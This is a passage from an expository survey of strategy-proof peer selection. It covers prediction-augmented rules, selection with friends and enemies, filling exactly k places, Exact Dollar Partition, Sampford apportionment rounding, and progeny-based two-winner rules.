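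When agents can cast any number of votes, the consistency and robustness of a strategy-proof rule add up to at most 1. Suppose x and y vote for each other, nobody else votes, and the prediction is x. If x withdrew its vote, only x would receive a vote and the prediction would be right, so x's chance of being selected would have to be at least the consistency. If y withdrew its vote instead, only y would receive a vote and the prediction would be wrong, so y's chance would have to be at least the robustness. Because the rule is strategy-proof, agents can't change their own chances by withdrawing their votes, so both bounds also hold in the original election. The two chances there add up to at most 1, so the consistency and robustness do too.

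A simpler lottery achieves the same two guarantees. For ρ = 0.75, it selects the predicted agent half the time and uses the ordinary permutation rule otherwise. Cembrano and colleagues object that this lottery fails a basic fairness condition (distinct from being monotone and proportional), under which an agent should win if it is the only one that all the others vote for. If the prediction names someone else, this unanimous favourite loses at least half the time. Under the adapted permutation rule, the favourite wins unless it comes first or second in the order, so in a group of a hundred it wins about 98% of the time.

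If everyone casts exactly one vote, the organiser can put the predicted agent last in the order and get a consistency of 1 with a robustness of 1/2. Without a prediction, the permutation rule guarantees 2/3, so its consistency and robustness are both 2/3. Choosing between these two versions with a coin toss gives a consistency of 5/6 and a robustness of 7/12. For single votes, the sum of consistency and robustness cannot exceed 3/2, so no rule with a consistency of 1 can have a robustness above 1/2.

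### When agents also care who else wins

Under strategy-proofness as defined so far, agents can still vote for a friend as a favour. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, add such motives to a related problem, in which a planner wants to give a grant to someone who needs it. The agents all know who is needy, but the planner doesn't. Each agent cares first about its own chance of getting the grant, and then wants friends to win and enemies to lose.

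If the planner knows who is on neutral terms with whom, it can use only the reports of agents who are neutral towards the person they are judging. Nobody then has a reason to lie, and if every two agents have a neutral acquaintance in common, a needy agent wins whenever there is one. Bloch and colleagues found similar rules for planners who know only the friendships or only the enmities.

If the planner does not know the relationships, no rule can achieve this in groups of four or more. The proof for four agents compares two situations. In the first, only agent 1 is needy, and agents 1 and 2 are enemies. In the second, only agent 4 is needy, and agents 3 and 4 are enemies. In both, all other pairs are neutral.

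In the first situation, agent 1 must win if everyone is honest. Suppose agents 1 and 2 then switch, one after the other, to the reports they would give in the second situation. Agent 1 cannot change its own chance by switching, and agent 2 must not be able to reduce its enemy's chance, or agent 2 would have a reason to lie. Agent 1 therefore still wins with certainty. Now suppose everyone is honest in the second situation, and agents 4 and 3 switch, in that order, to the reports they would give in the first. By the same argument, agent 4 still wins with certainty. Both sequences of switches end in the same set of reports, so agents 1 and 4 would both have to win, which is impossible because only one agent can.

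Bloch and colleagues therefore compare two imperfect rules. The first, a form of the random ballot, draws an agent at random and selects one of that agent's friends, choosing a needy one if possible. If the agent has no friends, the rule selects from the neutral agents, or from the enemies if there are no neutral agents. The second rule draws two agents at random and lets everyone else vote between them.

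If each person is needy with probability 0.3, the uniform lottery selects a needy person 30% of the time. The first rule does so 51% of the time if everyone has two friends and 83% if everyone has five, while the second never does better than 51%. But if everyone has exactly one friend, the first rule is no better than the uniform lottery. The second always does better than the uniform lottery when at most two of the three kinds of relationship occur in the group, so it is the safer choice where friendships are rare.

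## Filling exactly k places

Funding bodies and conference organisers usually have several places to fill. In a 2014 pilot by the US National Science Foundation, 131 grant applicants each reviewed seven of the others' proposals. Reviewers whose rankings agreed with the consensus earned bonus points for their own proposals. Aziz, Lev and colleagues object in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) that this rewards guessing what others think. Without the bonus, reviewers could improve their own chances by marking rivals down.

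With k places, strategy-proofness concerns an agent's chance of getting one of them. A rule is exact if it always fills all k places, so the agents' chances add up to k. The guarantee compares the winners' expected total votes with the total votes of the k agents who have the most.

### Without a lottery, some places must stay empty

Alon and colleagues proved that if agents may abstain, no strategy-proof rule that always fills exactly k places without a lottery has a positive guarantee. This holds for every k smaller than the number of agents, even when only one agent misses out. In that case, a positive guarantee requires only that if a single agent has all the votes, that agent gets a place.

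The proof works by counting places. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal compete for two places, and Cal misses out when nobody votes. Suppose also that Cal abstains, while Ann and Bob each either vote for Cal or abstain. There are four combinations of ballots, and the rule fills two places in each, making eight in total. Cal must get a place in the three combinations where he receives a vote. Ann's ballot cannot affect whether she gets a place, so the combinations in which she gets one come in pairs that differ only in her ballot. She therefore gets a place in an even number of combinations, and so does Bob. Three plus two even numbers is odd, so the total cannot be eight.

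With n agents, Cal's count is 2^(n−1) − 1, which is odd, and everyone else's is even, so the total is odd. But the total should be k · 2^(n−1), which is even, so the contradiction remains.

Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017), in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, restored a positive guarantee by letting the rule sometimes fill fewer than k places. For two places, they run the one-winner permutation rule twice on a fixed order of agents instead of a random one, once from front to back and once from back to front. Each run picks one agent.

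No agent has more votes from those ahead of it in the order than the first winner has, and none has more from those behind it than the second winner has. Every vote for the leader comes from an agent ahead of it or behind it, so the two winners together have at least as many votes as the leader. The runner-up has no more votes than the leader, so the rule guarantees the winners at least 1/2 of the top two agents' combined votes.

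Both runs may pick the same agent. If the order is Ann, Bob, Cal, and both Ann and Cal vote for Bob, then Bob wins both runs and the second place stays empty. The guarantee still holds, because the votes from agents ahead of him don't overlap with the votes from agents behind him.

Giving Ann the empty place would break strategy-proofness. If she had abstained, the two runs would have picked Cal and Bob. She would therefore gain by voting for Bob even if she had no one to nominate. Giving the place to Cal creates the same problem, because without his vote the winners would be Bob and Ann.

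No rule without a lottery can guarantee more than (k − 1)/k. Suppose k + 1 agents vote in a circle. At least one of them, x, is not selected, and strategy-proofness means x must still not be selected if it withdraws its vote. Only k agents then receive a vote, and x is one of them, so the winners have at most k − 1 of the k votes. For two places this limit is 1/2, so the two-direction rule is the best possible.

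Much less is known about larger k. The two-direction rule guarantees only 1/k of the best k agents' total, because it never selects more than two agents. In their 2025 paper on predictions, Cembrano and colleagues adapted the rule to use the organiser's prediction of the best k agents. When the prediction is correct, the winners' total equals that of the best k agents. The 1/k guarantee holds even if the prediction is wrong.

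*Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2024) gives a better rule for large k. The rule picks a winner from each of k small groups, using votes from outside the group. Every agent belongs to two groups, and no two agents share both. An agent who wins in both groups leaves a place empty, but the rule always fills at least half the places. With 50 places for 100 agents, it guarantees 1/4, compared with 1/50 for the two-direction rule.

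### What a lottery changes

A lottery can always fill every place and still have a positive guarantee. Alon and colleagues extend their random-split rule from one winner to k winners by selecting roughly equal numbers from each group and filling any remaining places at random. With two groups, the guarantee remains 1/4 for every k. If the number of groups grows like the cube root of k, the guarantee approaches 1 as k increases.

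Exactness still lowers the achievable guarantee in very small groups. Suppose three agents, x, y and z, compete for two places. If nobody votes, a symmetric and exact rule gives each a chance of 2/3. If x then votes for both y and z, x keeps its 2/3, so y and z also get 2/3 each. Since y and z have all the votes, the ratio is 2/3. If places may stay empty, x's chance when nobody votes can be below 2/3, which leaves more for y and z when x votes for them. Bjelde and colleagues found a rule for three agents that guarantees 3/4 this way.

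For two places in groups of any size, their best exact rule guarantees 7/12 and their best rule that may leave a place empty guarantees 2/3. But their upper bound is 3/4 for both kinds of rule once the group has at least five members, so requiring exactness may not lower the best possible guarantee in larger groups.

Fairness still greatly lowers the guarantee if it compares all agents by their vote counts. The derivation for one place carries over, with chances that add up to k. If agents may vote for any number of others, only the uniform lottery qualifies, and it guarantees k/n. If everyone casts one vote, each extra vote again adds the same amount to an agent's chance. That amount is at most 1/n when there are two or more places, because an agent with n − 1 votes cannot have a chance above 1. Suppose k leaders have √n votes each and nobody else has more than one. The winners' expected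 total is then at most 2k + 1 votes, while the highest possible total is k√n. For any fixed k, the guarantee therefore tends to zero as the group grows.

Repeating a strategy-proof single-winner rule until all k places are filled does not work either. Suppose three agents each divide one point between the other two, and the organiser draws winners with probabilities proportional to their points until two different agents have won. If everyone divides their point equally, each agent gets a place with probability 2/3. If the third agent instead gives its whole point to the first, its chance of winning the first draw stays at 1/3. But the first agent is now more likely to win that draw, which would leave the third agent competing only with the weaker second agent. The third agent's overall chance of a place therefore rises to 11/15, or about 0.73. Aziz and colleagues use this example to explain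 why they need a different construction.

### Exact Dollar Partition

Their rule, Exact Dollar Partition, takes its name from the dollar-division problem that de Clippel and colleagues studied. It works as follows:

1. Split the agents into groups of nearly equal size.
2. Let each agent review several agents outside its own group and divide one point among them.
3. Add up the points that each group's members receive, divide by the total number of points, and multiply by k. This is the group's share of the places.
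4. Round each share up or down by lottery, so that the whole numbers add up to k and each group's expected number of places equals its share.
5. Fill each group's places with its highest-scoring members.

Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with eight agents, A to H, in four groups of two, who compete for five places. Every group gets at least one place, and the lottery decides which group gets the fifth.

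| Group | Share | Top member's points | Top member's chance | Other member's points | Other member's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | A: 0.98 | 1 | B: 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.22 | C: 1.45 | 1 | D: 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.02 | F: 1.08 | 1 | E: 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.55 | H: 1.64 | 1 | G: 0.84 | 0.55 |

An agent's chance of selection depends only on its group's share and its rank within the group. It can change neither, because all its points go to other groups. Members of the same group also cannot help one another by colluding, so an organiser can put people with a conflict of interest in the same group.

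Using shares avoids a weakness of rules that fix each group's number of places in advance. Suppose 18 agents in three groups compete for six places. The first group gives all its points to the second, and the other two give all theirs to the first. A rule that takes two agents from each group must select two members of the third, although nobody gave them any points. Exact Dollar Partition takes four from the first group and two from the second.

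Aziz and colleagues prove two monotonicity properties. An agent's chance of selection does not fall if reviewers raise only that agent's score, and no agent's chance falls if the number of places increases. Both properties compare the same agent's chances in two situations, unlike monotonicity between roots.

Exact Dollar Partition can give a higher-scoring agent a lower chance of selection than a lower-scoring one. In the table, B has more points than G but less than half G's chance, because G's group has a larger share. An unsuccessful applicant could reasonably complain about this, even though no one can exploit it.

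### Testing the rule on simulated reviews

Aziz and colleagues tested the rule in simulations modelled on the NSF pilot. They assumed that 130 proposals had one true ranking, which every reviewer saw with random errors. They varied the number of places from 15 to 35, the number of reviews per person from 5 to 15, and the number of groups from 3 to 6. For each rule, they counted how many of the selected proposals were among the k truly best, and how many were among the k with the highest total scores.

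Among the other strategy-proof rules, the one that fixes each group's number of places in advance performed closest to Exact Dollar Partition. On average, Exact Dollar Partition selected 0.5% to 5% more top proposals than that rule, and the standard deviation of its results was 3% to 25% lower. With 30 places and four groups, it selected about one more of the highest-scoring proposals on average, and one to three more in the worst case.

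Another competitor, Credible Subset, draws k winners from the top scorers and anyone who could join them by withholding points from others. It did very well when it selected anyone, but it must sometimes leave all the places empty to stay strategy-proof. With 30 places and 15 reviews per participant, this happens in up to a third of draws.

Selecting the highest scorers did better than Exact Dollar Partition by about one proposal on average, which is a small loss in return for removing the incentive to lie. However, the simulated reviewers were all honest, so the experiments measure only the loss from strategy-proofness, not the damage it prevents. The reviewers also agreed on what makes a good proposal and were equally skilled, which is unlikely on a real panel.

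### Rounding shares by lottery

The rounding in step 4 has to be random. An agent can move points between other groups without affecting its own group's share. Without a lottery, a group's number of places would therefore have to depend only on its own share, or some agents could gain by moving points. If three groups compete for three places, the rule must then fix, for each group, whether a share of 1.5 becomes one place or two, and at least two of the groups must get the same number. When those two have shares of 1.5 and the third has 0, the rule fills either two places or four instead of three.

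Parliaments face the same rounding problem in apportionment, the division of seats among parties. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that Geoffrey Grimmett proposed in 2004. A party that deserves 8.4 seats gets 8 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, so its expected number is exactly 8.4. The method links the draws for different parties so that the total always equals the size of the parliament.

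Aziz and colleagues wrote their own procedure for Exact Dollar Partition. For eight places and shares of 1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8, it produces this lottery:

| Places for the five groups | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 |

Each row adds up to eight, and each group's average equals its share. The third group, for example, gets a second place with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

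Other lotteries have the same averages and give every agent the same chance. They differ in which groups get an extra place together, which matters to anyone who cares about several groups or parties. Correa and colleagues give an example with an 11-seat parliament, three left-wing parties and three right-wing ones. Under Grimmett's method, the left has no chance of a majority, but if 60 of the 1,100 voters switch from a left-wing party to right-wing ones, the left's chance rises to 10%. The procedure from Exact Dollar Partition produces the same increase.

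### Sampford rounding

Sampford rounding, a sampling method from 1967, avoids this reversal. Suppose every party has received the whole-number part of its share and r seats remain. Let p be the fractional part of a party's share. The organiser draws one party with probability proportional to p, then draws r − 1 more with probability proportional to p/(1 − p), allowing repeats. If all r parties are different, each gets one more seat. Otherwise the organiser starts again. The different weights in the first draw make each party's chance of an extra seat exactly p.

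In the example, the left's chance of a majority under Sampford rounding falls, as it should, from about 0.1% before the voters switch to about 0.001% afterwards.

Correa and colleagues conjectured that Sampford rounding satisfies a general condition called threshold monotonicity. Suppose the exact share of every party in a coalition rises or stays the same, while every other party's share falls or stays the same. The condition requires that, for any number t, the coalition's chance of winning at least t seats does not fall. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves the conjecture by moving the shares gradually from the old values to the new ones and showing that this chance never falls along the way.

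The condition uses total seats because looking only at extra seats, those beyond a party's guaranteed number, can mislead. In one example, parties A, B and C have shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 2.2 in a four-seat parliament, which then change to 1.03, 0.92 and 2.05. The chance that A and B both get an extra seat falls from 0.8 to 0, but only because A now has a guaranteed seat. Their chance of winning at least two seats between them rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

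An organiser could use Sampford rounding in Exact Dollar Partition without changing any agent's chance of being selected. A reviewer who wanted certain groups to win many places could then never help them by moving points from those groups to others. Under the 2016 procedure, moving points in this way can sometimes help those groups.

A stronger condition applies when the shares of every member of one coalition rise and those of every member of another fall, while the remaining parties' shares may change in any way. It requires the prospects of at least one of the two coalitions to change in the expected direction. The 2026 paper also proves that with seven or more parties, no lottery that rounds each share up or down and keeps the averages exact can always meet this condition.

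### Two places judged by progeny

Zhao and colleagues studied how to fill two places when agents are judged by progeny and can hide links but not add them. They compared the expected sum of the winners' progenies with the sum of the two largest progenies. This measure counts some people twice. In Ruth's tree, for example, Ruth's and Hal's progenies add up to 11, although there are only seven customers. An organiser who wants two winners with different followers would need another measure.

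The influential set contains the agents who would rank first if their own links were removed. A rule that selects only from this set cannot guarantee more than 1/2. If there are two equal stars, for example, only the centre that wins the tie is in the set, so the rule cannot select the other centre. Selecting the two lowest-ranked members of the set, or its only member if it has just one, achieves 1/2 without a lottery.

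To improve on this, Zhao and colleagues also consider agents who would rank second without their own links. Their rule always selects the lowest-ranked agent in this larger set. It fills the other place using the β-logarithmic rule with β ≈ 0.59. If the two sets are the same, the lowest-ranked agent already has a place, so the next one up is selected with probability 0.59 instead.

The agent who is certain to win has at least half the second-largest progeny, and the other place contributes at least 0.59 times the largest on average. If the second-largest progeny is a fraction ρ of the largest, the ratio is therefore at least

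(ρ/2 + 0.59) / (1 + ρ).

This is smallest when ρ = 1, which gives a guarantee of (3 + ln 2)/(4(1 + ln 2)), or about 0.545.

Zhao and colleagues prove a much higher ceiling of 23/27, or about 0.85. They derive it from a chain of four agents and the two kinds of network that result when one of them hides its link. Because the argument uses groups of four, the ceiling applies only to guarantees that cover groups of every size. A rule designed for large groups might exceed it.

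The rule does not always fill both places. With two equal stars, it always selects the centre that loses the tie but selects the other centre with probability 0.59, so the second place stays empty about 41% of the time.
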